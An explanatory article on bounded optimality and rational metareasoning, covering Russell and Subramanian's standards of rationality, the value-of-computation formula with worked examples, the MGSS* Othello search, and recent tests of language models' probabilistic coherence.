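# Bounded optimality and rational metareasoning: when is a resource-limited AI system irrational?

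## What a standard of rationality judges: actions, deliberation and programs

Rational metareasoning and bounded optimality are two standards for judging whether an agent with limited computing power behaves rationally. An agent here is anything that perceives things and acts on them, such as a chess computer, a mail-sorting machine or a person. Both standards took shape in artificial intelligence research in the 1980s and 1990s, and both start from the fact that deciding what to do takes time, during which the world can change. An agent is rational under rational metareasoning if each step of thinking was worth the time it took, and under bounded optimality if it runs the best program its machine could run for its tasks. The older standard, which economists and philosophers still use, judges only whether the agent took the best action, without allowing for the time that thinking takes.

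A chess example shows how judgments of actions, deliberation and programs can differ. In their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian imagine an ordinary personal computer playing grandmasters under tournament rules. Its program searches every line of play to the end of the game and then picks the best move. The method is sound and would play perfectly with unlimited time, but the program is still searching when its time runs out, so it loses without having moved.

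It is not obvious what went wrong. The fault could lie in the action, because the computer should have played a decent move at some point and it did nothing. It could lie in the deliberation, because the computer kept searching after another minute of search was worth less than the time it took. Or the mistake could be the choice to run this program on this machine, in which case no single moment matters much.

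### The basic terms

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of a bet with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If utility is just money, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing were two thirds, the bet would be worth nothing on average, so anyone who cares only about money should prefer the first bet. Someone who takes the first bet may still lose €10, because maximising expected utility requires good use of what one knows, not knowledge of how things will turn out.

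The agent function maps everything an agent has perceived so far to what it does next. For the chess computer, the percepts include the opponent's moves and the fall of the flag that marks a loss on time. The actions are its own moves, plus a null action, which it performs while it is still computing. Because the agent function covers what the machine does at each instant, in the lost game its output was a long run of null actions, however good a move the search would eventually have found.

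The agent program is the code that produces this behaviour, and the architecture is the fixed device that runs it. At each time step the architecture carries out a finite number of instructions, updates the program's internal state and emits an action (often the null action). The program and architecture together determine the agent function. The same chess program produces a different agent function on a much faster computer, because it outputs its moves earlier.

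Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible on a given machine if some program on that machine can produce it in time. This differs from computability, which requires only that a program eventually deliver the right output. Perfect chess is computable, but they claim it is not feasible on a personal computer under tournament rules.

The last term is the task environment, which combines the situations an agent faces, their probabilities, and the utility function that scores the results. Russell and Subramanian's main example is an automated mail sorter that scans the address on each piece of mail and sends the piece to a bin. The situations are random letters arriving at irregular intervals. Utility rises with accurate sorting and falls with rejected pieces and jams. A jam happens when the next letter arrives before the machine has dealt with the current one. Time pressure enters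 mostly through the utility function. Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline as part of that function, so that acting at any time before the deadline is equally good and acting after it makes no difference.

### Whose utility?

In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the utility function is external to both the agent and the environment. It defines the problem that the designer has to solve, not what the agent wants. An agent may represent the utility function explicitly, but it doesn't have to, and a mail sorter can be excellent at its job without representing accuracy. The probabilities also belong to the designer, who has a distribution over the environments that the agent may meet. In classical decision theory, by contrast, expected utility is calculated from the agent's own beliefs.

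In *Resource Rationality*, the philosopher Thomas Icard (2023) takes the same position on people and animals, arguing that the utilities used to judge an agent's rationality need not be the agent's own. A psychologist may stipulate them for an experiment, for example by awarding points for correct guesses. A biologist may use reproductive success, and an economist may infer utilities from people's choices. Others may want a measure of what is objectively good, including what is morally good. Each of these gives a usable standard, and the same behaviour can be rational by one but not by another.

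### How the idea developed

The complaint that real agents cannot meet the demands of rational choice theory goes back at least to Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and early artificial intelligence. In 1955 he proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with a model of behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have. He soon named this programme bounded rationality. He also suggested that part of what we call the environment may lie inside the organism's skin, so that a poor memory or a slow brain, like the weather, is one of the givens of the problem.

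Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing. A satisficing agent sets an "aspiration level" in advance, considers options until one reaches it, and stops there. Someone selling a house who accepts the first offer above a set price is satisficing. The method takes little effort and people plainly use it, but later researchers found it inadequate as a standard. Russell and Subramanian grant that it helps to describe real decision makers, but object that it never grew into general guidance on how to build a limited agent. For certain problems one could calculate the best aspiration level, while leaving the rest of the agent's design unchanged. In a 1987 workshop paper, *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz warned that simple satisficing methods can fall far short of what a more careful analysis would achieve, and that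 such losses can be serious in medicine.

The statistician I. J. Good kept the idea of maximising. His Type I rationality is the ordinary maximisation of expected utility, ignoring deliberation costs. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian quote this definition from a 1971 paper, and most later writers give the same date. Horvitz credits the distinction to a 1952 paper. According to its reprint, *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), that paper grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. If Horvitz is right, the idea predates Simon's article.

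In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under the theory, people should act on everything that follows logically from what they know, which includes the digit. To comply fully, the person would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, Savage was inclined to believe that changing the theory to allow for this cost would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

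Good's definition also doesn't specify the set of alternatives over which the agent should maximise. Russell and Subramanian take him to mean all the ways of deliberating about one particular decision. In chess, deliberating means examining positions in the tree of possible continuations. A type II rational player examines whichever sequence of positions, of those that fit within the time limit for the move, leads to the best choice. But finding this sequence may take far more computation than the search itself. Good proposed a fairly simple and nearly practical procedure for chess, but Russell and Subramanian judge it far from optimal, and they see no way for a type II rational agent to justify an imperfect procedure as long as the standard covers one decision at a time. They allow that Good may have meant something broader.

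One of Horvitz's examples of reasoning under this kind of pressure is a program in an intensive-care unit that watches a patient with worsening breathing and must decide whether to recommend a costly or dangerous treatment. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. Computing for longer makes the program's estimate of that probability more precise, but it also makes the patient wait. Horvitz has a physician specify in advance how quickly an answer loses value with delay, and multiplies the value of the estimate by that discount. The product rises to a peak and then falls. After the peak, the estimate keeps improving, but the delay harms the patient more than the improvement helps. If the patient's oxygen drops to a critical level, the discount becomes steeper, and a method that improves faster at the start becomes the better choice. In a more sudden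 emergency, such as a collapse in blood pressure, a stored rule that needs almost no computation may work better than either method.

The same paper contains an early use of the term "bounded optimality", by which Horvitz meant optimising computational utility, given assumptions about the expected problems and the limits on reasoning resources. In 1991 Russell and Eric Wefald called an agent bounded optimal if its program solves the constrained optimisation problem that its architecture presents. Russell and Subramanian later supplied the definitions above, which take the maximum over the programs that a machine can run, and proved that certain programs for simple tasks like mail sorting meet the standard. They also suggested that artificial intelligence as a whole could be understood as the study of bounded optimality, but said this claim "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

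### Four standards, and the chess program again

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards, which later work still uses. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) applies them to software that automatically searches for good machine-learning methods.

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, with no allowance for the time needed to find it.
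- A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that was best when it began to deliberate.
- A metalevel rational agent, which is Good's type II, chooses for each decision the best combination of computations and action, net of the cost of computing.
- A bounded optimal agent runs a program with the highest expected utility among all the programs its machine can run in its task environment.

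Rational metareasoning is the practical method for metalevel rationality. The agent chooses its computations by weighing their expected effect on the decision against the time and computing resources they use.

The program that lost on time meets only one of these standards, calculative rationality, because it would find the right move if given enough time. Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, which is a good reason to doubt that calculative rationality measures anything useful in a timed game. The program is not perfectly rational, but no program on that computer is, so failing that standard doesn't distinguish it from a strong chess engine that manages its clock well. It also fails the other two standards, because it kept searching long after the search was no longer worth the time, and because many other programs on the same computer would have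 scored more points.

Metalevel rationality and bounded optimality agree here, but they can disagree. Suppose a better program allows itself three minutes a move, and in one game it stops ten seconds before it would have found a winning sacrifice. Judged on that decision alone, it stopped too early, since it had time to spare. But the program may still be bounded optimal, if any rule that would have let it find this sacrifice would waste so much time in other positions that no program on the machine does better across all the games it will play. Russell and Subramanian compare judging programs instead of single decisions to the move in ethics from judging single acts to judging general rules. The difference disappears when the designer builds an agent for one decision in one situation, because then there is no wider policy to weigh.

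### What the word "irrational" describes

Icard separates two readings of "bounded rationality". On one, there is a single ideal, and the subject is the many ways in which limited agents fall short of it. On the other, limited agents have a standard of their own, and falling short of the unlimited ideal needn't be a fault. According to an essay on the website Edge, which applies the second reading to people, we may be comparing people to the wrong standard when their decisions depart from the classical theory. For example, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is useless if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

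A standard is also different from advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with arithmetic. The same axioms determine the correct answers for children and adults, but nobody would teach both groups the same way or claim that either reasons from the axioms. Likewise, a program can meet the standard of bounded optimality without containing any code about optimality.

The difficulty is that this judgment depends on the task environment, which the evaluator supplies. The program that lost on time may be the best one for analysing a small endgame overnight, with no clock or opponent, even though its code and computer haven't changed. An observer who saw only the lost game, and didn't know that the program had been written for overnight analysis, might call it irrational because they misunderstood its purpose.

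Icard accepts that verdicts about rationality are conditional on what it means for things to go well and what the agent's limits are. Given those assumptions, it usually follows mathematically that a particular way of proceeding is the best the agent can do. When a system falls short of a standard, the system may have a defect, or the evaluator's model of it may assume the wrong goal, machine or tasks.

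## The view that actions should be judged against an unlimited reasoner

An agent is perfectly rational if it does what a reasoner with unlimited speed and memory would have done with the same information. Defenders of this standard acknowledge that no person or machine meets it, but they hold that it is still the right one.

### The best agent function, and why machines can't produce it

Russell and Subramanian give the standard a precise form. An agent function f, placed in an environment E, produces a history of events, and the utility function gives that history a score, V(f, E). If the agent could meet any of several environments, V(f, E) is its average score across them, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has the function

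f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E),

which means the function with the highest value among all possible agent functions. The formula contains no machine. The maximum covers every mapping from percepts to actions, including mappings that no computer could carry out in time.

The best function is usually not feasible on machine M, which Russell and Subramanian write as f_opt ∉ Feasible(M). Working out the best action takes time, and in most environments the next percept arrives before a program has finished. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, following the philosopher John Pollock, gives the example of a person who makes 300 decisions in a week, with two options each time. That person has 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Good algorithms can skip most of the options in some problems, but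 not in all of them.

In the chess example, f_opt is the player that earns the most points on average against its grandmaster opponents. It accounts for the clock, so it moves before its time runs out. Given two drawn positions, it would choose the one in which grandmasters make mistakes more often.

The program that searches to the end of the game has a very different agent function, because running out of time does not change what it does. It is calculatively rational, but that describes only the answer it would eventually give, and the result of the game depends on what it does before then.

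Many researchers hoped to close this gap by writing a correct but slow program and then speeding it up. Russell and Subramanian believe such programs may be poor starting points, though they admit they haven't proved it. They also mention a proposal by Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman to limit the environment's complexity until calculative and perfect rationality coincide. The gap matters little when delay does no harm, as in the overnight analysis of an endgame.

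### The case for an unlimited standard

One argument for the ideal is that it says what counts as an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three conditions on preferences between gambles:

- Ordering: the agent can compare any two gambles, and if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it prefers P to R.
- Continuity: if Q lies between P and R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
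- Independence: if the agent prefers P to Q, it still does when the same chance of a third gamble R dilutes both.

If an agent's preferences meet all three conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. An agent that prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P at the same moment violates the first condition, and we can tell this without knowing anything about its brain or processor. The preferences must be held at the same moment because people who prefer P on Monday and Q on Tuesday may have changed their minds.

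Probabilities have a similar test. In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a language model forecast a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. Someone who buys a third of a unit bet on each narrow range and sells a third of a unit bet on the wide one makes about 0.011 whatever the stock does. A set of bets that guarantees a profit against someone's stated probabilities is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent, meaning that they fit some probability distribution, exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. The test uses only the stated probabilities, so we don't need to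 know how the model reached them or what the stock later did.

Another argument is that the ideal doesn't depend on the hardware, so f_opt stays the same if we move a program to a faster computer. To set a standard that allows for limits, we first have to decide which limits count, and Carr (2021), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, argues that for people there is no principled way to do this. We usually excuse limited memory and computing power, but not implicit bias or an inflated view of one's own driving. Yet many limitations of both kinds are common to nearly everyone, and people can partly overcome both. Carr concludes that where we draw the line depends on convention or context, and that only ideal norms avoid this arbitrariness.

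Carr supports this with a fictional thinker who jumps from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's four-square theorem with no steps in between. The inference is valid, so it can never lead from truth to falsehood, but most of us would call the resulting belief a lucky guess. Drawing on the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, Carr explains that people can rely on each other's reasoning only if they share a small set of rules that everyone can manage, and this inference isn't one of them. So the standard for limited thinkers forbids something that the ideal permits, and a different community could have settled on different rules.

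This argument is weaker for computers than for people, since an engineer can specify a processor and its memory exactly. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply from within philosophy, argues that anyone who wants robust norms has to confirm that the results of idealised theory also hold in other settings.

Carr's account suggests that the two kinds of standard have more in common than the dispute implies. On her view, "ought" always depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and on a set of circumstances that we hold fixed. Ideal and non-ideal norms use the same ranking but differ in whether they hold the thinker's limits fixed. Russell and Subramanian's definitions have the same structure. Both use V as the ranking, but perfect rationality requires the maximum over all agent functions, while bounded optimality, their proposed replacement,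 requires it only over the feasible ones. Even critics of the ideal therefore need V, although they don't need f_opt.

### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Russell and Subramanian complain that perfect rationality imposes "fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements". Philosophers usually express this objection as the principle that "ought" implies "can". In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground and Beth is standing nearby. Beth can't lift the truck, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to, though she may still have a duty to phone for help.

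The same seems true of thinking. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that nobody could check even 140 independent beliefs for consistency, because they can be true or false in 2¹⁴⁰ (about 1.4 × 10⁴²) combinations, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years to examine. (The encyclopedia calls these combinations pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.) Hughes gives a more everyday example of someone with a large body of evidence that makes the probability of rain in Paris next Wednesday exactly 0.67745. They can't work this out, so they believe only that it is between 0.5 and 0.8. Hughes thinks they are rational, and it's hard to disagree.

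Defenders of the ideal reply that a standard can be used to evaluate people without requiring them to meet it. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argue that meeting some standards, such as the highest ones in art, requires going beyond normal human limits. Their argument also covers a mother who can't bring herself to assess evidence that clearly shows her son committed a crime. The evidence still supports believing that he is guilty. Carr gives the example of somatoparaphrenia, a delusion in which patients insist that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else. We call the belief irrational even though they can't believe otherwise.

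These cases show that inability isn't always an excuse, but they don't settle whether it excuses a machine, because in each case someone else could have met the standard. Most people can recognise their own arm, whereas no program on any existing computer plays perfect chess. The encyclopedia similarly argues that a teacher can reasonably set a standard for an A that one class fails to reach, but that requiring a proof that 0 = 1 would be absurd. It also expresses doubt that Feldman and Conee's reply, which concerns belief, applies to rational action.

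Carr also answers that ideal rules can come with back-up rules. A library requires Kerry to return her books by six o'clock. At 5:40 she is an hour away, so now she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. The first rule still applies to her, and she has broken it, but the library also has a rule for what she should do next. Similarly, ideal rationality may require that people never forget evidence, while a back-up rule requires those who have forgotten some to reason well from what they remember.

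This keeps the ideal as a standard of evaluation, but the useful instruction now comes from the back-up rule. An engineer choosing a chess program has the same problem, because f_opt isn't among the options. Choosing the program that most resembles f_opt may not help either. Carr herself warns that the second-best option need not be the one closest to the best. In chess, for example, the exhaustive search resembles perfect play in its method more than a shallow search does, but it scores far fewer points.

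### If every real agent is irrational

If agents can only be judged rational or irrational by comparison with an unlimited reasoner, every real agent is irrational. Carr raises this worry about her own position: if we are all always irrational, calling someone irrational doesn't distinguish careful thinkers from conspiracy theorists. The philosopher Julia Staffel makes a similar point about probabilities in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015), noting that the usual theory has only two categories of agent, those who obey the probability axioms perfectly and those who don't.

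Her solution is to measure how far an agent falls short. Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020) develops this into a theory of degrees of rationality. In *Settling the Unsettled*, a critical notice of the book, Jackson (2021) explains that whether getting closer to the ideal is beneficial depends on what kind of good rationality is. Some goods are all or nothing, like a dream job, where coming second has no benefits. Others, like knowing a language, bring more benefits the closer one gets. Staffel argues that coherence is the second kind of good, because less incoherent agents lose less to Dutch books, and certain ways of moving towards coherence are guaranteed to make an agent's probabilities more accurate.

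The size of a Dutch book's guaranteed profit means nothing by itself, because a bettor can multiply all the stakes by any number. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test. Andrews and Sarkar get a graded measure by capping the total stake at one unit. The largest guaranteed profit then equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. This is one of the four distance measures that Staffel discusses. In the stock example, the model could become coherent by raising the first two probabilities by about 0.011 each and lowering the third by the same amount.

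The graded version is an improvement, but it also has problems. Babic objects that comparisons between incoherent agents are too sensitive to luck. Staffel says her theory only evaluates agents and can't be used to work out how a particular irrational thinker should change their mind. Jackson finds this disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers.

A more basic difficulty for machines is that this standard doesn't separate the shortfall caused by the program from the shortfall caused by the hardware. Suppose perfect play would earn 90 points in 100 games against grandmasters. Program A earns 50 on an old laptop, which is the most any program could earn on that laptop. Program B earns 70 on a large server, where a better program would earn 85. B counts as more rational by this standard because it falls 20 points short of the ideal, while A falls 40 short. But A's entire shortfall is due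 to its laptop, whereas a better program would recover 15 of B's missing points. The standard does correctly identify the stronger player, which may be all that someone choosing an opponent or a product needs.

### Testing language models against the ideal

Researchers now regularly test language models this way. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) checks whether seven models obey the law of total probability. A typical question gives the model a news source's track record and asks how likely one of the source's claims is to be true. In separate conversations, the model also estimates how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful and if it is careless. Suppose it answers 0.7 for the source being careful, 0.9 for the claim if the source is careful, and 0.4 for the claim if it is careless. The claim should then have a probability of 0.7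 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the model's direct answer was 0.65, its answers contradict each other. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives about 0.48 in this example.

All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, both less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, had the largest average gap, 0.37. All the models were almost perfectly consistent on synthetic questions that stated every probability. The gaps grew when the records used words like "usually" and the claim depended on several linked sub-claims. Haiku's average gap on those questions was 0.80.

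Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate unstable answers from stable contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but a single incoherence score doesn't show how their errors differed. GLM's answers mostly scattered around consistency as the wording changed, so averaging several of them would reduce the error. Gemini's contradictions tended to persist, and asking again doesn't remove them.

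Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models with their betting measure. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events on the next day, one event per conversation, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared error of the forecasts) from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

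In both studies, a failure means that a model's answers are inconsistent, so they can't all be correct. Potash found that larger gaps went with larger errors in every model. But a model can pass and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Their measure also depends on the questions, because adding events can increase the guaranteed profit but never reduce it. A model's distance from the ideal is therefore defined only for a given set of questions.

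Tests of expected utility measure whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared the value that models placed on lotteries with the average value of the lotteries' outcomes, and found that the two were closer in larger models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts that paid off if the model succeeded at a task, and tested whether models accepted the contracts that were worthwhile by their own estimates of success. A model could pass this test and still lose money if its estimates were poor.

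None of these scores accounts for the computation used. An unlimited reasoner would give matching answers in separate conversations, but a real model has to work out each answer afresh, without access to the others. In Potash's study, GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and its whole run cost $4. Grok 4.7 used about 7,200 tokens per answer, cost $70 and was less coherent. Potash found no link between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence, either across models or across rewordings of the same question. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning was wasted, since the models differ in many other ways and ran at different effort settings. Judging that would require knowing how the same model does with less reasoning, and how much a contradiction of two percentage points matters to the person who relies on the answer.

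The limits of computation also affect the evaluator. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) defines perfectly rational reasoning as reasoning that maximises expected utility, and measures irrationality as the shortfall from that maximum. To estimate the shortfall, it samples a fixed number of answers and calculates utilities within that sample. A larger sample could contain a better answer, so a model's measured irrationality depends partly on how much computation the evaluator has available.

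## The view that deliberation should be judged: the value of computation

Rational metareasoning treats every computation as a decision that weighs the computation's expected benefit against the time and other resources it uses. The agent therefore makes choices at two levels. At the object level, it chooses an action in the world, such as a chess move. At the metalevel, it chooses which computation to run next, or whether to stop computing and act.

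*Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) treats the metalevel choice as a choice between whole reasoning algorithms, and scores each algorithm by the reward it earns in the underlying problem minus the time and energy it uses. In the classic work, the choice is which single computation to do next.

### The formula

The value of a computation c to an agent with belief b is

VOC(c, b) = E[max_a E[U(a) | b′] − max_a E[U(a) | b]] − cost(c).

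Belief b contains the agent's estimates of what each action is worth, and b′ is its belief after the computation. The term max_a E[U(a) | b] is the agent's expected utility if it stops now and takes the action that looks best. The term max_a E[U(a) | b′] is the expected utility of the action that looks best after the computation. The agent can't know the result in advance, so the outer E averages over the results it considers possible. The last term is the utility lost by running the computation, usually because of the time it takes.

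The formula requires a forecast of how the agent's estimates will change, which is different from a forecast of how good the actions are. A chess program may be very unsure who is winning, but if it has good reason to expect that another second of search will hardly change its estimate, that second is worth little. In *Rational partial state-graph search*, a survey of game-playing methods, Frank counts this distinction among the main contributions of *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989).

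Leaving aside the time it takes, a computation never has negative value, as long as the agent's current estimate of each action equals the average of the estimates it might have later. The agent can still take the action it would have taken without computing. If no possible result would change its choice, the value is zero. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of part of a book by Russell and Wefald, lists two reasons not to compute: the computation can't make a difference, or the delay would do more harm than the computation would do good.

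Under the stopping rule, the agent acts when no computation or sequence of computations has positive net value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) accounts for sequences by defining the value of a computation c as the expected improvement from running c and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for everything the agent runs. Stopping has a value of zero, so the agent stops when no computation has a higher value.

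Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. A is worth 0.5 for certain. B is equally likely to be worth 0.75 or 0.15, an average of 0.45. An agent that acts now should choose A. But suppose it can first run a computation that reveals what B is worth. Half the time it will find that B is worth 0.75 and switch to B; otherwise it will stay with A. It can therefore expect ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625, an improvement of 0.125. If running the computation lowers the payoff by 0.10, its net value is 0.025 and the agent should run it, but if it lowers the payoff by 0.15, its net value is −0.025 and the agent should choose A at once.

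An agent that loses 0.10 by deliberating and learns that B is worth 0.15 ends up with 0.4, less than if it had not deliberated. Deliberating was still rational because the agent couldn't have known this beforehand. Likewise, an agent that would lose 0.15 by deliberating, and so chooses A without doing so, is rational even if B was in fact worth 0.75.

The value of a computation also depends on the alternatives. If A were worth 0.8, the agent would choose A whatever it learned about B, so the same computation would have no value. It would also have no value if A were worth 0.1, because B would be better either way.

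### What a delay costs

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) works through a fuller version of Horvitz's intensive-care example. The patient is a 75-year-old woman who suddenly has trouble breathing, and an automated assistant must decide whether to recommend a mechanical ventilator. If she has only mild respiratory distress, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody treats her immediately, she could have a cardiac arrest. The two options are equally good at some probability of respiratory failure, p*, and the assistant should recommend the ventilator only if the probability is above p*.

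The assistant calculates this probability from a large network of medical propositions, which can take a very long time. Until it finishes, it has only a range of possible answers, which narrows as it computes. Whether it should continue depends on where the range lies relative to p*. Suppose p* is 0.3 and the range is 0.5 to 0.9. The assistant should recommend the ventilator now, because more computation could not change its recommendation. If the range were 0.2 to 0.5, more computation might be useful.

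Horvitz and colleagues also define the expected value of perfect computation, which is how much the assistant would gain on average if it could learn the final answer instantly. No partial calculation can be worth more than this. If this gain is smaller than the harm from a short delay, the assistant can stop computing without estimating anything else.

This example also shows a limitation of subtracting the cost of computation from its benefit. According to Liu's summary, Russell and Wefald assume that the cost of a computation depends only on how long it takes. But a delay harms this patient only if she is in respiratory failure, which is what the assistant is trying to find out. Horvitz and colleagues assume that waiting doesn't hurt a patient who doesn't need the ventilator, so the benefit of treatment shrinks with time and p* changes as the assistant computes. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning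 for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of an autonomous drone. Gravity acts on the drone while it plans, so it must either incur a cost to stay in place or deal with having moved. In cases like these, the agent has to compare the whole expected outcome of acting now with that of acting later. Horvitz and colleagues' general definition does this, and it reduces to benefit minus cost only when the two are separable.

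### Why looking one step ahead fails

When the formula is applied to a single computation, it assumes that the agent will act immediately afterward. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption. It makes the value much easier to estimate, but it can make a useful series of computations appear to have no value.

Suppose again that A is worth 0.5, but the agent now estimates B at 0.35. It can run up to two computations. Each reduces its utility by 0.005 and moves the estimate of B up or down by 0.1 with equal chance. After the first computation, the estimate of B will be either 0.45 or 0.25. A looks better in both cases, so the result can't change the choice, and the computation has a net value of −0.005. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore takes A without computing.

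If the first computation raises the estimate to 0.45, however, a second one is worth running. It has an even chance of raising the estimate to 0.55, which is 0.05 better than A, so its net value is ½ × 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.02. If the first computation lowers the estimate to 0.25, the agent should stop, because another could raise it only to 0.35, which is still below A. The best plan is therefore to run the first computation, and to run the second only if the first raises the estimate.

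| Plan | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run one computation, then act | 0 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Run both, whatever the first result | 0.0125 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Run the second only after good news | 0.0125 | 0.0075 | 0.005 |

The benefit of 0.0125 is the gain of 0.05 multiplied by the one-in-four chance of two rises. The best plan uses less computation on average than running both computations because the agent stops after the first one half the time.

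Liu's summary distinguishes the single-step assumption from a milder simplification, the "meta-greedy" algorithm. A meta-greedy agent also compares individual computations rather than whole sequences, but it can try to estimate each computation's eventual effect. If it estimated that the first computation was worth 0.005 because of what might follow, it would correctly start computing.

### Playing Othello with the value of computation

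Russell and Wefald tested these ideas in a program for the board game Othello. Such a program builds a tree of possible moves and replies, then uses an evaluation function to score the positions at the ends of the branches. The standard method, alpha-beta search, examines every line of play to a fixed depth, except lines it can prove irrelevant to the result. Russell and Wefald's algorithm, MGSS*, instead expands one position at a time, generating all the moves from it and scoring the results. Before each expansion, it estimates the net value of expanding each position at the edge of the tree and chooses the position with the highest value. It stops when no expansion has positive value, then plays the move that looks best.

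To see how it estimates the benefit, suppose that the best move so far has value α, and that MGSS* is considering more search below a rival move. After the search, the rival will have some new value x. If x is greater than α, the program will switch and gain x − α. Otherwise it will gain nothing. The expected benefit is therefore

∫_α^∞ p(x)(x − α) dx,

where p(x) is the probability density of the rival's new value. MGSS* gets its probabilities from statistics on Othello positions. Search below the current best move can also be useful, because it may reveal that the move is worse than the second-best one.

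Examining many of the positions in a game tree has no value for the search. The player chooses the highest value and the opponent chooses the lowest, so a change deep in the tree often has no effect at the top. If the opponent already has a crushing reply to a move, finding that another reply is weaker than expected won't make the move any better. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, calls a position irrelevant if no change in its value could change which move looks best. The algorithm can skip all such positions.

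Russell and Wefald report that MGSS* soundly beat alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function while expanding significantly fewer positions. Russell gives figures for an improved version, MGSS2, which generates the moves from a position one at a time and can stop before generating them all.

| Alpha-beta search depth | Wins, MGSS2 | Wins, alpha-beta | Positions, MGSS2 | Positions, alpha-beta |
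|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 needed about a fifth as many positions as its opponent in the match at depth 2, and about a sixtieth as many at depth 6. This reduction is more informative than the wins, because Russell adjusted the program's time penalty in each match so that it would play at least as well as its opponent, and the match at depth 6 had only eight games.

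Searching fewer positions doesn't necessarily take less time, as Frank points out. MGSS* has to calculate the value of each expansion, and its running time grows faster than the size of its tree. At depth 6, MGSS2 could take up to 60 times as long as alpha-beta on each position and still finish sooner. At depth 2, it would lose its advantage if it took five times as long as alpha-beta on each position.

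MGSS* also has the weakness shown in the example with two computations. Frank explains that it stops searching once no single expansion would change its move, even if two expansions together would. Russell and Wefald themselves show that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". A later method by Eric Baum and Warren Smith drops the assumption when calculating the value of an expansion.

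### Deliberation as a sequence of decisions

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, replace the one-step calculation with a model of the whole process of deliberation. They treat it as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and receives a reward at each step. Here the state is the list of results that the agent has obtained so far. In each state the agent can run another computation, for a reward of −c, or stop, for a reward equal to the expected utility of the action that looks best. The value of a policy for thinking is then

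E[−cN + max_i μ_i(S_N)],

where N is the number of computations the agent runs, S_N is the state in which it stops, and μ_i is its estimate there of the utility of action i. In the example with two computations, the best policy runs 1.5 computations on average and has a value of 0.5125 − 1.5 × 0.005 = 0.505, compared with 0.5 for acting at once.

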